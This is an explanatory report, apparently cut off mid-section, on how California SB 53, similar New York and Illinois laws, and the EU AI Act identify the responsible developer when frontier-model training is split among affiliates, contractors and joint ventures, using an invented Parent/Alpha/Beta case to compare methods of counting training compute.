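# Who counts as the developer when frontier AI training is divided among affiliates, joint ventures and contractors

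## How a training run gets divided among companies

Several governments now place legal duties on companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The duties, which include publishing safety plans, assessing the risk of catastrophe and reporting serious incidents, apply once a model's training uses more than a set amount of computing. These laws fit a company that designs a model, trains it in its own data centre and sells it under its own name. They are harder to apply when a parent company, two subsidiaries, a hired laboratory and the owner of a data centre all contribute to one model, because each may truthfully report an amount of computing below the threshold. Identifying the responsible company then takes engineering to establish what each firm did and company law to decide when several firms count as one.

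### Training compute and the legal thresholds

A model of this kind is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run sets the weights, which start out close to random. The computer feeds the model a batch of text, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced that error, and repeats the process with the next batch. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run, and anyone with a checkpoint and suitable hardware can resume training from that point. The broad first phase, pretraining, gives the model its general knowledge. The next phase, post-training, consists of fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt guides the next adjustment.

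Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has covered; a chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) if no chip were ever idle. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, assumed a price of $1.80 an hour for Nvidia's H100, a chip of roughly that speed, and called the assumption optimistic. At that price, the chip time would cost about $50 million, and more in practice because no real run keeps its chips fully busy.

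A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law's duties begin. Heim treats crossing it as a reason to examine a model more closely, not as proof that the model is dangerous, and gives several reasons for using compute rather than another measure. More compute tends to produce a more capable model. A company can estimate the figure before training starts, and the data centre's owner can check it without seeing the company's secrets. Universities and small firms fall outside the law because they can't afford that much compute. Heim also argues that the measure is hard to game, since a developer that uses less compute generally ends up with a weaker model.

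That last argument holds only for the model's total operations, not for one company's share of them. If two companies split the work, each has a smaller figure to report, but the finished model is just as capable. How well a threshold resists gaming therefore depends on a second rule, about whose operations to add together. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from statutes that leave that rule vague.

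President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set the first threshold at 10^26 operations, and American states have since adopted the same figure. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026 to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a foundation model above that amount, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York and Illinois have passed closely matching laws that are not yet in force. The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which calls the three laws a de facto national standard. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, also uses 10^26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

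The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. ("Provider" is the EU's term for the responsible company, which the state laws call the "developer".) According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the threshold as under review, so it may change.

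Few companies have reached the American threshold of 10^26 so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts a handful of models above it, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold of 10^25 within months.

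### Roles in a run, and the companies that fill them

Someone has to design the run by choosing the model's architecture, the mix of data and the settings that govern learning. Someone also has to pay for the run, and someone has to operate the machines. A firm that supplies chips, a data centre or a cloud service on which others train is a compute provider. The data may come from the designer's own collection or from a vendor that writes, licenses or generates it. Some company owns the resulting file of weights, and the same company or another decides whether to release the model to customers.

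One firm can fill all of these roles, but when several firms share them, no single role obviously identifies the developer. The owner of the machines may not know what its customer is training, and a company that puts its brand on a model may never have trained anything. Payment is not much better as a guide, because investors and customers who order a finished product both pay for training.

Each of these firms is a legal person, which means a human being or an organisation that can own property, sign contracts and owe duties in its own name. A company is a separate legal person from its shareholders, even when it has only one. A parent company controls its subsidiary, most simply by owning all the shares. A parent and its subsidiaries are all affiliates of one another. A joint venture is a business that two or more otherwise separate firms run together, often through a new company that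 they jointly own and sometimes by contract alone. A contractor need not have any ownership tie to its client.

Read literally, a duty on "a person" who trains a model applies to each company separately. The number of companies in a run can therefore change the legal result even when the chips, data and model stay the same. In the rest of this report, a "divided run" means the training of one model by two or more legal persons.

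### Division by stage, by place and by component

The simplest way to divide a training run is by stage. One company trains a model up to a checkpoint and hands the file to another, which trains it further. A few years ago this split would hardly have mattered for a compute threshold, because nearly all the computing went into the first stage. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes fine-tuning and similar steps as far less compute-intensive than pretraining, and notes that published estimates usually leave them out. That description is now dated. MPost's *Cursor Taps SpaceX Power* reports that Cursor, which sells AI tools for programmers, scaled up reinforcement learning more than twentyfold for version 1.5 of its own coding model, Composer. As later stages grow, the company that receives the checkpoint may end up doing a third or a half of all the computing.

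A run can also take place at several sites at once. A large model does not fit on a single chip, so even within one building engineers split the model, the training data or both across thousands of chips. The chips must repeatedly exchange their changes to the weights so that they all continue from the same values. Exchanges between distant sites travel through fibre-optic cable, and the speed of light sets a minimum delay. One remedy is to let each site take many training steps alone and only occasionally reconcile its weights with those of the other sites.

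Electricity is the main reason to split a training run across sites. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter essay from autumn 2024, gives the example of a developer that needs ten gigawatts and might more easily find two gigawatts in each of five places. The essay leaves open whether a run could span data centres that belong to different companies. Later that autumn, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on machines lent by some thirty independent contributors across three continents. That run showed that training can span machines with different owners, but it used less than a thousandth of 10^26 operations, so it is little evidence of whether a frontier run could do the same.

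A company that runs one training job across five cities has still done all the computing, so its total doesn't change. Location becomes a legal problem when different companies do the training at different sites, or when a rule measures each site separately. Hyperdimensional gives an example of the second case, based on proposals current in 2024 to make data centres verify the identity of customers who buy enough computing to train a very large model. Such a customer could split the run into three or four pieces and stay under the threshold at every facility.

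Division by component is harder to detect, because the outside contribution arrives as a file or a data set and not as a stage of training. In the usual form, one firm trains a large "teacher" model at great expense, the teacher answers many thousands of questions, and another firm trains a smaller "student" model on the answers. The student gains much of the teacher's ability, and training it may take a small fraction of the computing used to train the teacher. The answers are one kind of synthetic data, meaning training material that a model generated. A firm can also sell synthetic data without a particular student in mind. In a third form, called merging, two firms each train a version of the same starting model, and someone averages the two sets of weights, number by number. The merged model can combine abilities from both, and merging takes almost no computing.

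One company can use several of these techniques at once. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described in its paper on the R1 model how it had made a set of smaller models by fine-tuning open models, pretrained by Alibaba and Meta, on about 800,000 samples it had prepared with R1. Each smaller model combined DeepSeek's computing with that of one other company, Alibaba for the versions built on Qwen and Meta for those built on Llama. All of them were far below 10^26 operations, and DeepSeek had no American threshold to avoid. It wanted capable models that were cheap to run, and Alibaba and Meta had published the pretrained models online for anyone to use.

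### Why companies divide the work

Commercial motives probably explain most divided runs. Chips and power are scarce, so firms rent from whoever has them. A laboratory that is good at reinforcement learning may see no point in repeating someone else's pretraining. Corporate groups set up subsidiaries for tax, to hire abroad, to bring in outside investors or to contain liability, and AI teams end up in them for reasons unrelated to AI law. The Hyperdimensional essay, although hostile to thresholds, expressed little worry that the leading laboratories would split up runs to hide them. It was concerned about a less visible actor.

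Cursor's dealings with SpaceX in 2026 show how quickly relations between firms can change during training. Cursor had said that limited access to large-scale computing was holding back its models. SpaceX merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February, and in April it agreed to let Cursor use Colossus, xAI's supercomputer in Memphis. In return, SpaceX got an option to buy Cursor later in the year at a valuation of $60 billion or, as MPost describes the terms, to invest $10 billion in the partnership instead. At that point SpaceX looked like Cursor's compute provider, though the option was an unusual term for such an arrangement.

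By the summer the arrangement was closer to a joint project. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, told customers that the company was developing a model whose training had started from scratch in Colossus, according to 鲍's *SpaceX与Cursor最快本周三发布联合AI模型，剑指Opus 4.8及GPT-5.5*, a July 8 report on a Chinese financial news site. Grok 4.5 came out that month, while SpaceX's purchase of Cursor was still pending. Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* calls Grok 4.5 the first model the two companies built together. On August 14, two days after the release of Grok 4.6, Cursor (2026) announced that the purchase was complete.

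When Grok 4.5 went on sale, one group owned the machines, two companies had built the model, and the deal that would make one of them a subsidiary of the other had not closed. Nothing suggests that anyone chose this arrangement with a regulatory threshold in mind. To name the developer that day, a regulator would still have needed facts that a joint announcement does not establish, namely who directed the run, who held the weights and how much control SpaceX already had over Cursor.

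### The running case: Parent, Alpha and Beta

Some facts about real arrangements are missing, so it helps to test each law on an invented case that supplies them. A company called Parent owns all the shares of two subsidiaries, Alpha and Beta. Alpha pretrains a general-purpose model and passes the checkpoint to Beta. Beta applies reinforcement learning and releases the finished model to the public.

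| Company | Owner | Work on the model | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | outside shareholders | no training of its own | 0 |
| Alpha | Parent (100%) | pretraining | 0.9 × 10^26 |
| Beta | Parent (100%) | reinforcement learning, release | 0.5 × 10^26 |
| Whole model | | | 1.4 × 10^26 |

Training the model took 40 per cent more than the American threshold of 10^26 operations, but neither company reached that threshold alone. The split does not keep either company below Europe's threshold of 10^25, since Alpha used nine times that amount and Beta five times. A group would need to divide a training run of this size among at least fourteen companies to keep each share from exceeding 10^25.

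How much computing the model took and who is responsible for it are separate questions. The amount of computing is a fact about the model, and the figure of 1.4 × 10^26 would be the same if Parent had done everything itself or if Alpha and Beta had been unrelated companies. Responsibility could lie with Alpha, which did most of the computing; with Beta, which finished the model and put it on the market; with Parent, which controls both and may have planned the whole project; or with more than one of them.

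California reserves its most demanding duties for developers that, "together with" their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. Suppose Beta earns $20 million a year and its whole group earns $3 billion. If Beta is a developer, the law counts the $3 billion. But the rule that combines affiliates' revenue does not by itself combine their computing when deciding whether Beta is a developer.

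## Recording who did what and adding up the computing

To decide whether Beta is a developer, a regulator needs to know more than its total of 0.5 × 10^26 operations. The regulator also needs to know who planned the model, whose money and machines the subsidiaries used, and what other computing went into the model. A compliance officer inside the group needs the same facts sooner, because some legal duties begin before training ends. Both should make a written record of each stage, then add up the computing, before turning to the statute.

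### A record for each stage

For every stage of training, the record should show who decided to run it, paid for it, supplied the chips, held the weights and could have stopped it. No single document covers all of this.

| What to establish | Documents that usually show it |
|---|---|
| Who decided on the run and its design | project approvals, the files that set the run's data and settings, payroll records for the engineers in charge |
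| Who paid | budgets, invoices, intercompany agreements |
| Who supplied the chips | compute contracts, leases, usage logs |
| Who held the weights | licences, storage permissions, file-transfer logs |
| Who could stop the run | termination clauses, administrator rights on the cloud account |

An intercompany agreement is a contract between companies in the same group that sets what one charges another for staff, services or technology. Groups write these agreements largely for tax purposes, and tax authorities check whether the prices are realistic, so the agreements tend to describe in some detail which company does what. The description may still be out of date or written to suit the group, and the other documents can be used to check it.

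A licence shows who had the right to use the weights, while a transfer log shows who copied them. If Parent's engineers download every checkpoint, Parent holds the weights too, even if the licence gives Beta exclusive rights.

The record should note whether each company could have stopped or changed a training run, and on what grounds. Any data centre can halt a customer's training by cutting off the service, typically because the customer hasn't paid. That is a much weaker power than being able to end a run because the model is turning out badly, or to change its data halfway through.

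Dates matter as much as names in these records. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate a model's total training compute before the main pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week period for notifying the Commission starts then. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking the total while the model is in development or use. California's definition of a frontier developer, in AGORA's copy of the statute, likewise covers a person who has only "initiated" training and who "intends to use" enough computing. The whole 1.4 × 10^26 would have been foreseeable on the day Alpha started if Parent's January budget already included money for Beta's reinforcement learning, but not if Beta's managers thought of the second stage six months later.

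European law already requires much of this paperwork. According to the European Commission, providers must keep technical documentation covering the training process, computing resources and energy consumed, and must give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request. California requires a public transparency report before a frontier model's release, but the report has no entry for training compute. State rules on ownership disclosure and audits may supply some of the missing information, but a group that wants to show it stayed below 10^26 operations should keep its own evidence.

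### Signs that two runs are one project

Two companies can each keep an accurate record and still disagree about whether they worked on the same model. Evidence of shared checkpoints, code, staff and budgets helps to settle the question.

A private checkpoint that passes from one company to the other is usually the best evidence. Engineers can compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each file, and matching hashes show that Beta started from the exact weights Alpha finished with. Later training often leaves most weights close to their starting values, so an expert with both files can often tell that one model descends from the other even without the transfer log. A checkpoint that anyone can download is much weaker evidence. DeepSeek, for example, built its small models on weights that Alibaba and Meta had published.

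Shared code is weaker evidence, since laboratories worldwide use the same open-source training software. It is stronger evidence when both companies work in one private code repository, or when Alpha's code prepares the model for a step that only Beta will carry out. Payroll records can show that Alpha employed the engineers who ran Beta's reinforcement learning. A budget can show that someone approved both stages together, with one target for the finished model's abilities and one release date.

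None of these signs is enough by itself, and they often have innocent explanations. Sister companies commonly share a payroll department and a cloud account while building unrelated products. The most persuasive evidence is probably a plan, written before the first stage ended, that assigns the second stage to a named company. Such a plan is hard to explain as coincidence, and it also shows who was in charge.

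A finding that the participants are working on a single project determines which operations the regulator counts in the computing total. It doesn't make the participants a single company. Two rivals with no common shareholders can build one model together, and a parent can own two laboratories that compete with each other.

### Measuring one stage

The annex to the Commission's guidelines allows providers to estimate training compute in any reasonable way and describes two common methods. One works from the hardware:

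C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the run's length in seconds, H is each chip's peak operations per second, and U is the average fraction of that peak the run achieves. Suppose Alpha trains on 50,000 chips for 3 million seconds, or about five weeks, with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and 40 per cent utilisation. Multiplying the four numbers gives 6 × 10^25 operations, or 0.6 in units of 10^26. If the number of chips changes during the run, Alpha applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

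The other method works from the model itself. For many large language models in which every weight takes part in every calculation, the figure is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out how the weight should change. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens also comes to 6 × 10^25 operations.

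Having two methods is useful when companies keep separate records, because the hardware figures come from whoever ran the machines, while the model's size and data come from whoever designed it. If Alpha's engineers report 0.6 and the estimate from the usage logs is 1.2, either the utilisation figure is wrong or the cluster was also doing something else. Under the annex, an operation counts the same whatever the precision of the numbers, so a company can't reduce its total by switching to lower-precision arithmetic.

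Providers are allowed to be wrong by up to 30 per cent of the figure they report, as long as they document their assumptions and use their best judgement. A provider that reports 0.8 × 10^25 operations may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold. Only a reported figure below about 0.77 × 10^25 rules this out. Dividing the run does not in itself widen the margin, because if each company's actual use is within 30 per cent of the figure it reports, the same is true of the total. The much bigger danger is that a stage is left out of the total altogether.

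### What the European method includes

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. To decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, where the guideline figure is 10^23 operations, a provider adds up only the computing that directly changes the model's weights. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, the provider must use a "cumulative" figure, which generally includes all computing that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

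The broader figure covers the computing used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, including data the engineers throw away. In the annex's example, a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computing for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. A company that merges models or starts from existing weights adds the computing that went into those earlier weights.

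Several items stay out of the total:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public data
- tests that measure a model without improving it, such as safety evaluations
- research that improved the model only by teaching people something, including failed experiments in generating data
- the training of a teacher model
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning
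- repeated calculations that engineers use only to save memory.

The exclusion for teacher models is probably the most important one for divided runs. Suppose Alpha uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher and Beta uses 0.2 × 10^26 to train a student. The student's European total includes Beta's training, plus the computing used to generate the teacher's answers if they are private, but not the computing used to train the teacher. This makes little difference in Europe, since both models are well above its threshold of 10^25. If a state with a threshold of 10^26 adopted the same rule, neither model would reach that threshold.

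Six months before the Commission published its annex, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) proposed a different answer in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They argued that reusing an existing model can save up to about nine-tenths of the training compute, and that regulators should allow for a saving of up to tenfold when comparing such a model with a threshold. Beta's student could then count as up to 2.0 × 10^26. This adjustment tracks ability better than the raw count does. The Commission's rule misses more but is easier to apply, because the tenfold saving is an estimate and experts could reasonably disagree about whether a given student's multiplier should be three or eight. Pistillo and Villalobos also noted that the experiments behind such estimates had other purposes.

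The guidelines also treat any development after the start of the main pretraining run as part of the same model, whether the provider does it or someone else does it on the provider's behalf. A company therefore can't restart the count by paying a contractor to do the fine-tuning. Different rules apply when an independent company modifies the model for its own purposes, so the record needs to show who each company was working for.

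The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act. But the European Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. A provider that counts differently will probably have to defend its method.

### Counting the whole project

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would count considerably more. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* sets out seven principles for measuring how much money and computing a model took. The paper is about how such standards should work in general, not about any particular law.

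They argue that a developer should count everything it spent on the project, including rejected versions, teacher models and data preparation. They reason that these activities contribute to the final model's abilities, and that a narrow rule encourages companies to move their spending into whatever it leaves out. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of training R1, the stronger model that had served as V3's teacher. They also criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending in its guidelines that developers count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches of work.

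Two exemptions limit the total. Developers may leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, because counting it would penalise caution. They may also leave out the computing behind models and data that others have published free of charge, because nobody can reliably trace how much computing went into everything on the internet, and anyone can already get an openly available model.

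Under the remaining principles, developers may use reasonable estimates, but they have to justify every estimate and exemption in an itemised report that an auditor can check. Regulators should set separate thresholds for cost and for computing, and update both regularly. The separate cost threshold is especially helpful when work crosses company boundaries, because a firm that buys a million answers from another firm's model knows what it paid but may never learn how many operations they took.

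Price can help to check a claimed amount of computing. Generating synthetic data with 0.2 × 10^26 operations would take around 11 million hours on Nvidia's H100 if the chips ran at half their peak speed, as the Commission's annex assumes in its examples. At Heim's optimistic $1.80 an hour, that would cost about $20 million. A contractor that charged $300,000 for the data is unlikely to have used that much computing, unless someone else supplied the chips. An unusually low invoice is therefore a reason to check the record for who supplied them.

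The paper's definition of a developer is its most relevant part for divided runs. Casper and colleagues say one developer can consist of several legal entities "in formal partnership". They chose this definition so that companies working together on a model could not each report a separate, smaller total. They acknowledge that detailed standards would still have to address crowdsourced projects, in which many strangers contribute machines or data.

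The paper also identifies a gap in its own exemption for open resources. A company could publish a half-finished model, then build on it as if it were any other free resource from the internet. In the running case, Alpha could post its base model online for Beta to download, and Alpha's computing would no longer count toward Beta's total. The paper suggests that regulators continue to count anything the same developer released recently, for example within six months before work on the new model began. Since a partnership counts as one developer, this rule would also cover two firms that had agreed to split the work this way.

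A company can escape the fix by waiting seven months, although its base model may no longer be competitive by then. The word "formal" is a more serious weakness. According to the paper, the definition closes the gap when the companies have a contractual agreement, but Parent can direct Alpha and Beta without any contract between the two, because it owns all their shares and can appoint the same managers to both. A rule about partnerships might not cover that case, but one about affiliates or common control would.

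The European method has no such gap for weights, because the total for a model that starts from existing weights includes the computing used to produce them, whether or not they are public. It does have a similar gap for data, because the exclusion for publicly accessible synthetic data has no time limit and covers even data that the provider published itself.

### One model, three totals

The choice of counting rule can decide whether a model is above the American threshold. In a variant of the running case, the whole project still takes 1.4 × 10^26 operations, but they are divided differently. Alpha abandons several early runs before it trains the base model that it passes to Beta, and Beta buys private synthetic data from a contractor for its reinforcement learning. Nothing from the abandoned runs goes into the finished model except what the engineers learned. All figures are in units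 of 10^26 operations.

| Work | Computing used | Weight updates only | EU method | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Alpha) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning (Beta) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Private synthetic data (contractor) | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Discarded runs (Alpha) | 0.3 | – | – | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

If only updates to the finished model's weights count, the total is 0.9 and the model falls short of 10^26. The EU method adds the contractor's data and gives 1.1. Counting the whole project, as Casper and colleagues recommend, also adds the discarded runs and gives 1.4. All three totals are far above Europe's threshold, so the choice there affects only the number the provider reports.

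The annex does not mention discarded training runs by name, but they fit its exclusion for computing that helped only by teaching people something. If Alpha had resumed from a checkpoint saved during one of them, however, the operations up to that checkpoint would have contributed to the final weights, and the EU total would rise. File histories can show whether training resumed from such a checkpoint, which is another reason to keep them.

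The EU total of 1.1 also has a 30 per cent error margin, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.77 to 1.43. This uncertainty would not matter in Europe, but California's threshold of 1.0 lies inside that range, and its statute contains no error margin.

### What California's text leaves open

According to AGORA's copy of California's counting rule, the total "shall include" the first training run and any significant later changes, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, that "the developer applies" to an earlier model. The rule therefore counts all fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos had complained that President Biden's executive order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted, and recommended counting it once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original training compute.

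On that reading, the base model and the reinforcement learning both count toward the model's total, which is 0.9. The statute has no rule for synthetic data or discarded runs. A company could argue that neither counts, because every item on the list changes the model's weights and generating text for later use does not. The state could reply that "shall include" introduces examples, not a complete list, and that the computing a model is "trained using" naturally includes the computing that produced its training data. The state's argument is weaker for the discarded runs, since they produced different models that nobody kept.

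The contractor's 0.2 therefore determines whether the model crosses the threshold. If it is left out, California has no frontier model to regulate, and the question of who developed it does not arise. A cautious company would probably treat the model as covered, since publishing a report is a small burden compared with the consequences of losing the argument.

A second uncertainty comes from the words "the developer applies". They fit a company that fine-tunes its own earlier model or someone else's. They are harder to apply when Alpha does the original run, Beta does the reinforcement learning, and it is not yet clear under the statute which of them is the developer. The model's computing total then depends on who is responsible for it, and vice versa.

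By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider how complicated they are to apply, whether a company can know its status before training, and whether outsiders can verify that status. A list of included and excluded activities, like the one in the Commission's annex, would help with all three. The department could recommend such a list, but the legislature would have to enact it.

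### Runs that nobody declares

All of these methods depend on someone disclosing each stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers what happens when nobody does. It compares a training run split among several cloud companies to financial structuring, in which a customer breaks a large cash deposit into small ones so that the bank doesn't report it.

How large a model someone could train this way is still uncertain. Rahman (2026) tried to estimate it in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper for a July workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. He built a simulator from published experiments on training across slow connections and used it to predict how well the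 method would work at sizes nobody has tried.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the paper, a developer could pass 10^26 operations with less than $4 billion of hardware, divided among sites too small to trigger the monitoring rules the paper considers. The summary describes that cost as unappealing but not prohibitive for someone determined to build a frontier model. The result extrapolates well beyond existing experiments, so it is a reason to take the possibility seriously but does not show that it works. According to *Hardware-Level Governance*, it is also unclear how far training with little communication between sites can keep up with the frontier.

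Rahman's countermeasures are whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on both the memory and the computing power of unregistered clusters. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier post from MIRI, describes how they might work under MIRI's proposed treaty. Governments would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Adding a memory limit would nearly double the cost of evasion. A secret run would then need tens of thousands of sites, five times as many as without the limit, and technicians would have to visit each one. The post concludes that a missing shipment of chips, an inspection or an employee who talks would very probably expose such a project.

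No American or European law has a registration system of that kind, so regulators can't count on most of these measures today. The two that work best without one are whistleblowing and forensic accounting, which traces a project through its payments. They also suit ordinary divided training runs better than secret ones. A group that trains through several subsidiaries for commercial reasons still pays for its chips, records the cost and usually combines its companies' accounts at the end of the year. An accountant who starts from Parent's consolidated accounts can find both Alpha's cloud bill and Beta's.

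A compute provider can't do the same. If Alpha rents from one cloud company and Beta from another, the first has records of the pretraining and the second has records of the reinforcement learning, and neither has a reason to suspect that the total is 1.4. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that a run spread across several providers would be difficult to detect unless the providers shared information. A provider legally required to know its customers might learn that Parent owns Alpha, but it wouldn't know what Beta was doing elsewhere.

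A provider's figure for its own share may also be wrong. Its bills show how many chips the customer rented and for how long, but often not how hard they worked. For Alpha's base model, 50,000 chips at full speed for 3 million seconds would have performed 1.5 × 10^26 operations, two and a half times the true figure of 0.6 × 10^26. Someone who relied on the bill would conclude that Alpha had crossed the American threshold alone. Correcting the number requires the customer's own logs. The company that holds the finished weights is usually the best one to ask for them, because it can say where its starting checkpoint came from, and the supplier of that checkpoint can do the same.

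## Naming the developer under the California, New York and Illinois laws

Once the regulator has a record of each stage and a total for the model, it reads the statute. In the running case the total is 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the finished model is above the American threshold, but the regulator still has to find a company that fits the definition of a developer.

### California's definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies on four definitions. They do not all measure the same thing.

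| Term | Test | Whose figures count |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | the model's |
| Frontier developer | a person who trained a frontier model or initiated its training, and who has used or intends to use that much computing | the person's |
| Affiliate | a person that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another | – |
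| Large frontier developer | a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | the developer's and its affiliates' |

A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Alpha's base model and the finished model are both foundation models, but only the finished one is a frontier model.

A frontier developer must have trained a frontier model or "initiated the training of" one, and it must be a person that "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. The computing requirement adds little when one company does everything, because whoever trained the model also used the computing, but it can determine who counts as the developer when a run is divided.

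Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A large frontier developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models to the state. Only large frontier developers face civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

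### Affiliates count for revenue but not for computing

SB 53 defines "affiliate" but uses the word only once, in the revenue test, which counts the revenue of the frontier developer "together with its affiliates". The computing test has no such phrase. Courts often infer from such a difference that the legislature left the words out on purpose, and a lawyer for Alpha or Beta would certainly argue that it did so here.

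The revenue rule is reasonable because a subsidiary with $20 million in sales can call on its parent's lawyers and safety staff, so the group's $3 billion is a better guide to what it can afford. It is harder to justify counting affiliates' revenue but not their computing. The legislature's aim, stated in its findings, of not burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier" doesn't explain the difference, since Beta is not such a company. The drafters probably pictured a single company training its own model and did not consider a divided run.

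Only a company that is already a frontier developer can be a large frontier developer, so the group's revenue is irrelevant until a company passes the computing test. The act does not define the "control" that makes two companies affiliates, but this hardly matters when Parent owns all the shares.

### Who is covered in the running case

On a literal reading, SB 53 covers none of the three companies. Beta trained the finished model but used only 0.5 × 10^26 operations. Alpha began the training but used 0.9 × 10^26 and did not intend to use more. Parent did no computing itself. California would have a frontier model with no frontier developer, and nobody would have to report to the state if the model helped someone build a weapon.

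A court might be reluctant to accept that result. The act requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which include giving the government timely information about dangerous models. Liberal construction can help a court choose between two possible meanings, but it doesn't let the court add a missing phrase. A company facing penalties could also argue that it deserved clearer notice.

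The literal reading is weakest on the word "used". Many AI companies rent their chips, so a company must be able to use computing power on machines that someone else owns and runs. Otherwise, cloud providers would be the developers of many models. If using computing power means arranging for it and directing it to one's own purpose, Parent may have used all 1.4. If Parent approved one budget for both stages, chose the size of the model and assigned the work to Alpha and Beta, it would then meet both conditions through its own conduct, and the subsidiaries' shares would not need to be added together.

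Parent could reply that "initiated" refers only to timing. The statute pairs "has trained" with "has used", and "initiated" with "intends to use", which suggests that "initiated" is meant to cover runs still in progress. That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't settle who initiates a run when a parent orders it and a subsidiary's engineers carry it out.

Parent has a better argument under company law, because owning a subsidiary does not by itself make the owner responsible for what the subsidiary does. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company counts as an operator of its subsidiary's polluting chemical plant under a federal clean-up law only if the parent managed or directed the operations that concerned pollution. Ownership and ordinary supervision were not enough. The Court also presumed that people who served as officers of both companies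 were acting for the subsidiary when they made decisions about its plant.

A California court would not have to follow a decision about a federal environmental law, but it could usefully apply the same distinction. Approving Alpha's annual budget is ordinary supervision, while setting the model's design, reserving the second stage for Beta and deciding when to stop the run would all count as directing the training itself.

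The developer definition can also be read to cover Beta. It refers to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, which include the original training run whenever a developer modifies a "preceding foundation model". They do not require the developer to have trained the earlier model itself. On this view, Beta used the computing in Alpha's base model by building on it, so Beta's figure is 1.4. This reading has real support in the text, and it applies the definition to the company that releases the model.

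Counting the base model's training compute would also cover far too many other companies. A bank with $5 billion in revenue would become a large frontier developer if it downloaded an openly published model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and spent a few weeks fine-tuning it for its call centre, because it would have "used" those operations. The statute's phrase "other material modifications" might exempt trivial fine-tuning, but the bank's work is not trivial. A court could avoid this result by counting the base model only when both companies had planned the two stages together, but it would have to invent that limit.

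The reading that covers Parent is therefore the stronger of the two if the record shows that Parent directed both stages. It is then probably better than the literal reading as well, because it gives "used" the meaning it must already have for companies that rent chips. If Parent merely owned the shares, and Beta's managers came up with the second stage six months later, the literal reading would probably prevail, leaving California with no developer to regulate.

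### When the developer and the releasing company differ

A gap can remain even when one company clearly crosses the threshold. Suppose Alpha uses 1.1 and Beta 0.3, for the same total of 1.4. Alpha is a frontier developer whichever reading a court adopts, and the group's revenue makes it a large frontier developer. It must publish a framework and report incidents.

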